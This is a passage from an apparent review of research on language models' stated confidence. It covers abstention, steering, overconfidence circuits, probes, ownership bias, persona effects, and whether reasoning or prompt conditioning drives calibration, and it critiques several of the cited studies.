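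They then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. They told the model that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and advised it to abstain if it saw no clearly correct answer. The prompt did not mention confidence. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% on the full set.

GPT-4o's token confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. Many individual decisions were still unpredictable.

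Stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models stated their confidence in a separate run, so the number itself can't have influenced the decision to abstain. Whatever a model draws on to state its confidence also seems to affect whether it abstains when nobody asks for a number.

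The researchers tested for a causal effect in Gemma by steering. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. These figures imply that the model got roughly half of the additional questions it answered with the high-confidence push right, so steering mainly changed how willing it was to answer.

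The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting cases where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with cases where the two were close. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to answer rather than abstain (option 5), and not confidence in general.

A follow-up analysis attributes 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, and 26.2% to a change in how much confidence Gemma needed before it answered. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5, the option to abstain, was more probable than every answer. The measured shift is therefore nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain.

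In the final experiment, the researchers told the models to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a given percentage. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, but GPT-4o did not follow the rule exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best.

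They also probed Gemma's activations in the first round, after it had read all four options and just before it answered. The activations predicted 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence, and most of the variation they predicted in one was independent of the other. The activations were much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59. The model can thus have an internal signal that affects its behaviour and its stated confidence but is only weakly related to whether its answer is right.

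### Circuits that raise the number

Self-evaluation may explain why a model's stated confidence varies between questions, but models also tend to state high confidence overall. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the parts that cause this tendency. Each model answered a factual question and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99.

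When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and left the other text unchanged. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers, such as 85 and 90, over low ones, such as 15 and 20, after each answer. In some cases, the model favoured high numbers much more after its own wrong answer than after the correct one. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections inside the model raised its stated confidence.

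Researchers found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and called it a "Confidence Mover Circuit". Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly the same across question sets. For Qwen, eight of the top ten components on one set of factual questions were also in the top ten on the two others.

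Zhao and colleagues report that the circuit responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is right. Together with the overlap between question sets, this supports a version of the habit explanation in which models are biased towards high numbers whatever the question. This is consistent with the results from Gemma 27B, because a model can vary its confidence from case to case and still be too confident overall. However, the circuit was found in much smaller models, and no experiment has yet connected it to the activations at the line break.

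Intervening on the top ten components greatly improved calibration on PopQA, one of the factual question sets.

| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, best steering strength | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Llama, none | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, best steering strength by Brier score | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Llama, activations replaced by an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

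Replacing Llama's activations gave the lowest calibration error but a worse Brier score than steering. The replacement probably lowered the stated confidence to the right average level but removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Improvements were smaller on multiple-choice academic questions, where the best interventions cut ECE by about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

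### Separate directions for being right and stating confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miao and Ungar, examines whether the activations that predict a correct answer are the same as those that predict high stated confidence. Their main measurements come from the base Qwen2.5-7B model on math problems. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its chance of solving the problem.

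A probe on the solving prompt predicted how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, with an R² of 0.55. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe on the rating prompt predicted the model's stated confidence with an R² of 0.85.

The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this result shows only that the two probes' directions are no more similar than unrelated ones would be.

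Miao and Ungar therefore also removed the ten directions most useful for predicting accuracy and tested how well a probe could still predict confidence. It kept 96% to 99% of its R². In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%, depending on the layer. The two signals are largely separate, though the drop to 72% means they may overlap somewhat.

The similarity between the two directions depended on the prompt. In a different comparison, based on average activations for high and low values, it was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating followed by a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with assessing it. But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the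 problem must have caused the change.

Steering along the confidence direction changed the stated confidence in all three model families tested. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average confidence was 64.7% without steering, 23.1% with strong downward steering, and 99.0% with strong upward steering. Some of the prompts used to find the direction included instructions to keep confidence below a given value, so the direction may partly represent compliance with such instructions.

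Miao and Ungar connected the two signals from outside the model. For each problem, they used a probe to predict the model's accuracy, then steered the stated confidence towards that prediction. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These gains reflect how good the probe's predictions are and how easily steering can move the stated confidence. They aren't evidence that the model could have used the accuracy signal itself, because Miao and Ungar needed the correct answers to train the probe.

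### A useful signal and an uninformative number

A model's activations can predict whether its answer is correct much better than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). A probe on its activations at the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.837.

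Researchers fit a probe to find whatever combination of activations best predicts correctness, but the model does not necessarily use that combination when it states its confidence. In Gemma 27B, for instance, probes could predict correctness from the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect on the stated confidence. A probe may also succeed because it distinguishes easy kinds of question from hard ones, without any evaluation of the particular answer.

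Information about whether an answer is right can affect the probabilities of the confidence numbers a model might write, yet be lost when the model picks one. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.87 and "60" 0.13 after each right answer, but 0.77 and 0.23 after each wrong one. The probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but greedy decoding writes "95" every time, so the AUROC of the written numbers is 0.5. The probability-weighted average that Soru and Marshall used for forecasts would preserve the difference, giving about 90 after right answers and 87 after wrong ones.

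Training can make the written number more informative. Cacioli sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 other questions and trained it to state a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. An unplanned second version included those questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain.

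The trained model almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77.1% of the time when it wrote 95%. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The training may have connected the existing internal signal to the stated confidence, or it may have taught the model a new way to recognize questions it tends to get wrong. Cacioli's experiment can't distinguish the two, because he did not trace how the model computed its confidence after training.

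## What the stated confidence responds to besides correctness

A model's stated confidence can change even when the chance that its answer is right stays the same. Remarks before the question or an instruction to answer as an expert can raise that confidence. It also depends on how a correct answer is worded and on whether the answer appears in the model's turn or the user's.

### Scores near the top of the scale

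Zhang and colleagues compared 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135 between stated and token confidence across individual questions. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

Averaging makes the correlation look misleadingly strong. With one average per combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.483, largely because instruction-tuned models have higher values than base models on both measures. The correlation between averages was 0.261 among base models and −0.005 among tuned ones.

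Stated confidence is only weakly linked to correctness, partly because many models give nearly every answer a score close to the top of the scale. Suppose four equally common kinds of answer are right 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. A model that states 85% for all of them is 20 points too high on average, and its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check first. If it instead states 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, it ranks the four kinds perfectly, but every score is still 20 points too high. Spreading out the scores can therefore improve ranking without improving calibration.

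Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. When stated scores were more spread out, they correlated more strongly with token confidence but were also further from it. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5 and 0.71 for its Qwen3 successor. The average correlation fell from 0.340 for the Qwen2.5 generation to 0.218 for Qwen3. These comparisons don't prove that widening the spread would raise the correlation, and they measure agreement with token confidence, not correctness.

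Tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. But their stated scores followed token confidence at least as well as those of base models, with a correlation of 0.172 against 0.118, though that difference could be chance. Stated and token confidence can also correlate strongly when accuracy is relatively low, as they did on a task about humorous misspellings of the names of films and artists. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence on this task may depend on how familiar a name looks.

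For open-ended questions, one study compared the average stated confidence with how closely five sampled answers agreed in meaning. Across ten tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage of text.

Even a weak confidence signal may help when software combines many answers. Zhang and colleagues combined 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-nano by voting. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when votes were weighted by three levels of stated confidence, and 78.3% when they were weighted by a score from 0 to 10. However, the prompt for the equal votes didn't ask for confidence, so some of the gain may have come from asking, which could have changed the answers. Counting the answers from the other prompts without weights would separate this effect from that of the weighting.

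### Examples and remarks in the prompt

Confidence scores in the prompt influence the scores a model writes. Zhang and colleagues gave base models two solved questions as examples and varied the confidence score attached to each. When both examples had the same score, the models' scores varied less and followed token confidence less closely. A very high example score pushed most of the models' scores to between 8 and 10. Example scores that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6, tended to work best.

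The researchers also put praise, criticism or irrelevant text before the examples, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on all eight tasks. The praise included "You are a genius", and one irrelevant remark was "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." In a fourth condition, they told the models to make their stated confidence match their token probabilities.

| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
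|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

Praise raised stated confidence most, but criticism raised it too, even though it gave the model a reason to be less confident. Irrelevant remarks had about the same effect as criticism, so part of the increase seems to come from putting any extra text before the task. Every increase was below 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The loss of information was larger, as the correlation between stated confidence and token confidence fell by a third to a half. The instruction to match token probabilities did not significantly change either measure.

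### Personas

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. They told the models to take the role of an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. They showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

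To compare a role with the model's estimate for itself, they calculated

(confidence in role − accuracy in role) − (own confidence − own accuracy).

If a model expects to get 60% right as itself and 80% as an expert, but gets 50% right both times, its overconfidence rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a difference of 0.20. For all three models, this difference was positive for experts and negative for laypeople, while accuracy changed little.

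When models played the role of a layperson, they gave low estimates but didn't answer like laypeople, who would probably get fewer questions right. Their estimates therefore reflected the role more than the accuracy of their answers. Similarly, a developer who starts a prompt with "You are an expert in chemistry" may get higher stated confidence without more accurate answers.

Details such as the role's gender and age also affected the estimates. Llama and Claude stated confidence below their accuracy in all the demographic roles. The gap was larger when they played women than men, and larger for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates differed little between roles. The findings on race are unclear, because the paper's introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, while its results describe Llama as especially underconfident in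 that role.

### Asking for confidence before the answer

Separating the estimate from the answers also reduced overconfidence when the models had no persona. Xu and colleagues call this method Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. They compared it with a standard prompt that requests a confidence with each answer, and with a quiz prompt that requests ten answers and an estimate of how many are right. The figures below are calibration errors averaged over nine combinations of subject and level. The paper's column of averages appears to swap Claude 3 and GPT-4o, so these averages were recalculated from its nine individual results for each model.

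| Model | Confidence with each answer | Ten answers and an estimate together | Estimate in a separate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The quiz prompt is the closest comparison because it also has the model estimate a number out of ten. When the models made that estimate without answering in the same reply, calibration error was much lower for Llama and Claude and somewhat lower for GPT-4o. The paper gives GPT-4o's reduction from the standard prompt as 58.4%, but that is Claude's figure, and GPT-4o's was about 43%.

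The method helped most on hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, it reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.485 with the standard prompt to 0.161. On college biology, where Llama was right about 90% of the time, it raised Llama's error from 0.014 to 0.171 by making its estimates too low. The method thus lowers stated confidence even where the model wasn't overconfident.

Xu and colleagues also tested both prompts on GPT-4o with 100 difficult open-ended questions. The model answered 36% correctly, and its average stated confidence was 78% with the quiz prompt and 25% with the separate prompt. The paper reports expected calibration errors of 0.42 and 0.06, but the second figure can't be right, because this error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.11 here. An error of 0.11 would still be a large improvement.

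A user given an estimate of six out of ten can't tell which four answers to check. Because the model makes the estimate without access to its answers, a mistake in one of them can't lower the number.

### Answers in the model's turn or the user's

When the answer is in the context, its place in the conversation affects the model's stated confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They did this with each of the four options and asked how confident the model was that the option was correct.

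Across six open models, confidence stated as a percentage averaged 18.1 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. When the models instead used phrases from "very low" to "very high", which were then converted to numbers, the average difference was 26.8 points. For OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, the difference was 11.2 points with percentages and 22.2 with phrases. The effect also appeared on school mathematics and other questions without listed options.

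Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They suggest that having given an answer counts as a reason to be confident in it, since otherwise the model would have given another. In the multiple-choice test, however, they put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model wouldn't have chosen, so the effect doesn't require the model to have produced the answer. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position may not account for the whole difference.

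The result is not what one might expect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, because a model that mainly deferred to the user would state more confidence in the user's answer.

The researchers recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident it is. For confidence stated as a percentage, this reduced ECE by an average of 0.179 on the multiple-choice test. Each question has four options and only one is correct, so the model's confidences in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was about 198% to 315% with the answer in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% with it in the user's. When confidence is this inflated, almost any change that lowers it will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

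Further training added more to the overconfidence than the chat format did. When the researchers asked for percentages, ECE averaged 0.393 for the six base models, 0.548 for the tuned versions without a chat template, and 0.608 with one. The paper cites a possible explanation from Leng and colleagues (2025). The reward models that score replies during RLHF often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct, so training may teach a model to sound sure.

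### The content and wording of the answer

Kim and Kang tested more directly how much stated confidence depends on the answer's content. They placed an answer after the label "Guess:" in the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. The answer was either the correct one from the question set or a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. They did not tell the model where the answer came from. For trivia questions, they also compared the standard form of a correct answer with an alternative form, as "JFK" is for "John F. Kennedy".

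| Comparison | Average difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Correct answer minus another model's wrong answer | 0.056 |
| Standard form minus alternative form of a correct answer | 0.114 |
| The model's own wrong answer minus another model's wrong answer | 0.044 |

The form of a correct answer thus affected confidence about twice as much as correctness did. Counting only questions where the two forms differed, the gap in confidence between them was 0.152. The models also tended to write the standard form themselves. It matched 77% of their correct answers, while the alternative matched 18%. When the correct answer to a trivia question appeared in its alternative form, the models gave 0.019 more confidence to the wrong answer than to the right one.

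The correct answer received more confidence than the wrong one in only about a third of the 12,540 pairs. In 46% the two were equal, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. But each pair needed a wrong answer from another model, so most of the questions were hard. The models themselves answered only 23.6% of them correctly, and may often have been unable to tell which answer was right. They did give low confidence, 0.183 on average, to answers that made no sense for the question, such as the answer to a different question.

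*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports a similar weakness across ten methods of estimating confidence and 11 models. Most methods' scores changed little when the prompt or the wording of an answer changed, but they also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. A simulation in the paper shows why standard tests can miss this. Suppose the chance p of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and a method always reports p, whatever the answer. Its ECE is close to zero, and its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6 (about 0.17). Its AUROC is 5/6 (about 0.83), because right answers come more often from easy questions. A method can therefore score well by identifying hard questions, even if it assigns equal confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

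### Readiness to commit to an answer

Stated confidence also predicts whether a model will stand by its answer, often better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Kumaran, tests this in two stages. First, the model answers a question and, in a separate prompt, states its confidence. Neither prompt mentions the second stage. In that stage, the model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit to it or abstain. If it commits, the answer supposedly goes to a user; otherwise the reply becomes "I don't know."

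Kumaran calculated two AUROC values for the same stated confidences. The first measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and the second measures how well they separate answers the model later commits to from those it abstains from. The "decision–truth gap" is the second value minus the first.

The main test used four models without reasoning text on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median gap was 0.13 for confidence phrases and 0.20 for numbers, but only 0.018 for token confidence. Token confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for phrases. The median for numbers leaves out one of the eight combinations of model and question set, in which Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

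Stated confidence can predict whether a model abstains better than it predicts whether an answer is correct, even if it reflects only an imperfect estimate of correctness. Suppose a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 70%. Stated confidence then predicts every decision to answer or abstain, giving an AUROC of 1, but it still doesn't perfectly predict which answers are right.

To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict and examined the remainder. When confidence was stated in phrases, the remainder still predicted later decisions (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When he reversed the procedure, the remainder of token confidence predicted both correctness (0.69) and decisions (0.63).

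Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit. He argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be random noise and would predict neither the model's later decision nor whether its answer was correct. This argument holds only if the noise doesn't also affect the decision. A model might overrate a wrong answer because it contains a familiar name, then commit to it for the same reason. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as it did in the experiment. The result shows that stated confidence and the later decision share something that has little to do with whether the answer is right. That shared part could be a readiness to commit or a repeated mistake about correctness.

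In every combination of model and question set, the models still abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The gap for stated confidence remained when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the abstention prompt, so the sentence didn't cause the gap.

The stated confidence of four reasoning models predicted whether they would abstain better than it predicted whether their answers were correct. This held in 15 of 16 pairings of model and question set, and the median gap was 0.16. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain, predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66.

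## Whether conditioning or reasoning explains the effect

Suppose a user adds "and say how sure you are" to a question, and the model's answer or its stated confidence becomes more accurate. One explanation is that the added words made the model produce a different kind of text, with its usual format, caution and numbers. Another is that they made the model weigh evidence and alternatives it would otherwise have skipped. Better wording would help if the first explanation is right, whereas the second suggests giving the model room to weigh evidence and alternatives.

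### The case for conditioning

The first explanation draws on the view of language models as simulators, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in the essay *Simulators* (2022). The essay distinguishes the model, which is trained to continue any kind of text, from the characters whose words it produces. On this view, a model can continue text about the capital of Australia as a geography teacher or a careless student would, depending on the prompt, so it has no single opinion about the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, develops the related idea that a prompt works like an observation, and the model predicts what would follow it.

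The mixture account applies this view to confidence requests. The request shifts weight towards text in which people state percentages, such as quizzes, forecasts and careful advice. The model's output then takes on the usual tone and numbers of that text, which can happen without any check of the answer.

Conditioning explains several findings that would not be explained by the model examining its answer. Answers were worse after "I'm 100% sure" than after "I'm 90% sure", and an irrelevant remark about a toaster raised stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the percentages from models without reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. People also tend to round to multiples of five.

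One objection is that developers train instruction-tuned models to do more than predict text, so how often a phrase appears in human writing needn't determine how often these models use it. Another is that this view, like the mixture account, can fit almost any result after the fact.

### The case for reasoning

A language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a hard question answered in one word gets very little. Writing out intermediate steps adds computation and lets later tokens depend on the results. If a confidence request makes the model write "Sydney is larger, but parliament sits in Canberra", both the answer and the stated confidence can reflect that comparison. The strongest form of this explanation implies that any other instruction that led the model to write the same steps would have the same effect.

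Reasoning most naturally explains better ranking, which requires information about the individual answer and not just lower confidence overall. Some of this information can come from the model's internal self-evaluation, without any written steps.

Weighing evidence doesn't always help, however, as the harmful Bayesian prompt showed in forecasting.

### How both can be true

A language model generates reasoning as it does any other text, by predicting it from the text that came before. The reasoning then becomes context for the answer and the stated confidence. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the conditional probabilities of these three parts. A model that reasons is therefore still conditioning, and no experiment on its output could show otherwise.

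Researchers can test a narrower question: how much of the request's effect comes through the content of the reasoning, and how much is direct.

Suppose that after a plain confidence request, 20% of reasoning texts mention a rival answer, and that an instruction to consider uncertainties raises this to 60%. Stated confidence averages 70% when the reasoning mentions a rival and 95% when it doesn't. The overall average then falls from

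0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90%

to

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95% = 80%.

But the same fall would occur if the instruction left the reasoning unchanged and took 10 points off every number. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change either the prompt or the reasoning while holding the other fixed.

| Test | Prediction if the cue in the prompt is what matters | Prediction if the content of the work is what matters | Evidence below |
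|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid reasoning text | The effect remains | The effect shrinks to what the model can compute without writing | Partial |
| Replace the request with an equally long neutral instruction | The effect disappears | The effect disappears, unless the new instruction leads to the same work | Indirect |
| Lengthen the reasoning | Little change, unless the added words suggest doubt | Improvement while the new text adds evidence or alternatives | Direct |
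| Alter the reasoning and keep the prompt | Little change if the tone stays the same | Large change | Direct |
| Keep the reasoning and alter the prompt | The number changes | Little change | Direct |

The neutral instruction controls for both explanations. If it had the same effect as the confidence request without leading to any extra work, the cause would be the additional text itself, not its meaning. Zhang and colleagues provide related evidence from tests of irrelevant remarks, but they added those remarks to a confidence request instead of replacing it.

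### No reasoning, and more of it

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied the length of reasoning in DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used 270 questions, about half of them mathematical and most of the rest factual. The model had to reason for a fixed number of tokens before giving its answer and confidence. If it tried to stop early, they added "Wait" and let it continue.

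They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure based on repeated sampling. The model answered each question ten times without reasoning, and another model grouped the answers by meaning. With pᵢ as the share of answers in group i, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If eight are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", H is about 0.50 with natural logarithms. Higher values indicate more uncertainty. The table compares the two methods.

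| Questions | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, about 200 tokens of reasoning | AUROC, semantic entropy | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, about 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 39% | 55% |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 51% | 53% |
| Mathematical | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 27% | 56% |

The result is clearest on factual questions, where accuracy barely changed, so better answers can't explain the rise in AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. In mathematics, the model also got many more answers right, which changed the errors there were to detect. Stated confidence came close to semantic entropy after 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions and 3,500 on mathematical ones. Sampling ten short answers also took about 200 tokens.

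The experiments varied more than length. The prompt included an instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence while reasoning, which the model could follow only when it was allowed to reason. Adding "Wait," lengthens the text but also suggests doubt, because the word often precedes a correction. Neutral filler of the same length would help separate these influences.

Podolak and Verma also gave DeepSeek's reasoning text to GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the probability of each possible final answer. The entropy of these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. From this they conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to draw on and has to write out the alternatives before it can state its confidence.

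The conclusion is too strong. DeepSeek's stated confidence on factual questions was better than chance even without reasoning. In Gemma, activations formed before the confidence request affected the stated confidence even when the model wrote no reasoning. DeepSeek's scores and the reader model's also had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they were not the same signal. The reader model's results do show that the written text contains enough information to judge the answers about as well as DeepSeek did.

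More reasoning doesn't help indefinitely. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) added "Wait," after reasoning models had finished to make them continue, but calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma's largest gains came from allowing some reasoning where there had been none, so the useful alternatives may mostly appear early in the reasoning.

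Comparisons of naturally long and short reasoning can't show whether conditioning or reasoning explains the effect. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. Hard questions probably cause all three, since a model tends to write more when it has trouble finding an answer.

### Changing what the reasoning contains

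Yoon and colleagues tested content more directly. They edited the reasoning that DeepSeek R1-32B had written for two sets of factual questions, then had the model give its answer and confidence again. One edit removed the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. Another removed or reworded phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". A third cut alternatives, corrections and changes of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer. GPT-4.1 made the second and third edits. The table gives the results for trivia questions.

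| Reasoning text | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and corrections | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives from the reasoning hurt calibration most, making it about as poor as with no reasoning, although accuracy didn't fall. Removing the passage about confidence made much less difference. So a request that leads a model to think about the question may be more useful than one that leads it to write about its own certainty.

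Without the phrases of doubt, by contrast, the model became more overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. It mostly stated either 95% or 65%, and was usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%. The tone of the reasoning seems to have affected the general level of confidence, as the conditioning explanation predicts, while the ranking of answers by confidence seems to have depended more on the substance of the reasoning.

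One weakness of the third edit is that it made the text shorter as well as one-sided. Deleting the same number of words from the supporting steps would have shown how much of the harm came from losing the alternatives. Even with that control, a model that only predicted which number usually follows a one-sided argument would also write a high one. The experiment is good evidence that content matters, but not that the model weighs it as a person would.

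The researchers also cut the reasoning off at points from 0% to 100% of its length, in steps of 10%, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. In reasoning models, calibration generally improved as more of the reasoning was included. In ordinary tuned models, it showed no consistent improvement and in some cases got worse. Their step-by-step text seldom considers alternatives, so each added portion provides less basis for a confidence estimate.

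Both explanations apply to another of the paper's experiments. Yoon and colleagues showed ordinary models three examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1-32B before each trivia question. The calibration error of GLM-4, a Chinese open model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The examples contained no information about the new question, but they cued the models to produce a kind of text that includes rival answers and checks.

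In their main comparison, Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models against ordinary versions of the same underlying models on six question sets. The reasoning models were better calibrated by every measure in 33 of 36 cases. Comparing Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off would be an especially clean test because the model stays the same, but the paper's result for this comparison shouldn't carry much weight. The figures for Qwen3 with reasoning are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on every measure in both results tables, so one set is probably a copying error.

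### The same reasoning in a different context

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found in *Reasoning Shift* that the text around a model's reasoning affects its stated confidence, so the content of the reasoning isn't all that matters. They had Qwen3-32B reason about problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. They then removed the last 64 tokens of each reasoning text, placed the rest after different openings, and asked the model for its confidence in the solution so far.

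| Text placed before the problem | Share of solutions given the highest confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| 128 tokens of irrelevant text | 68.0% |
| 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text | 90.4% |
| An earlier exchange about another problem | 78.4% |

The irrelevant text came from Shakespeare's plays. The reasoning was the same in every row, so the change in confidence came from the context alone.

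The context also changed how much further checking the model did. The researchers took shortened reasoning from runs that already had extra context and let the model continue it for 64 tokens. The model finished its reasoning in 21% of cases with no added context and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "Wait" appeared in 11% of continuations without the added context and 5% with it. So the prompt influenced the number both directly and through the reasoning the model went on to write.

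In a related test, the resulting checks also differed in quality. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again." to Gemma 4 31B's reasoning about olympiad problems. With the irrelevant text still in place, 68.3% of the model's final answers were right. When they removed that text but kept the same reasoning, the model checked for longer and got 71.8% right.

This is strong evidence against the claim that content alone determines stated confidence. It supports the simulator view less strongly, because the added text did not suggest confidence or any particular kind of speaker. A very long opening might make it harder for the model to use the relevant part of its context. This explanation is less likely with 128 tokens, but the change at that length was only 6 percentage points.

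### Reasoning that makes wrong answers look certain

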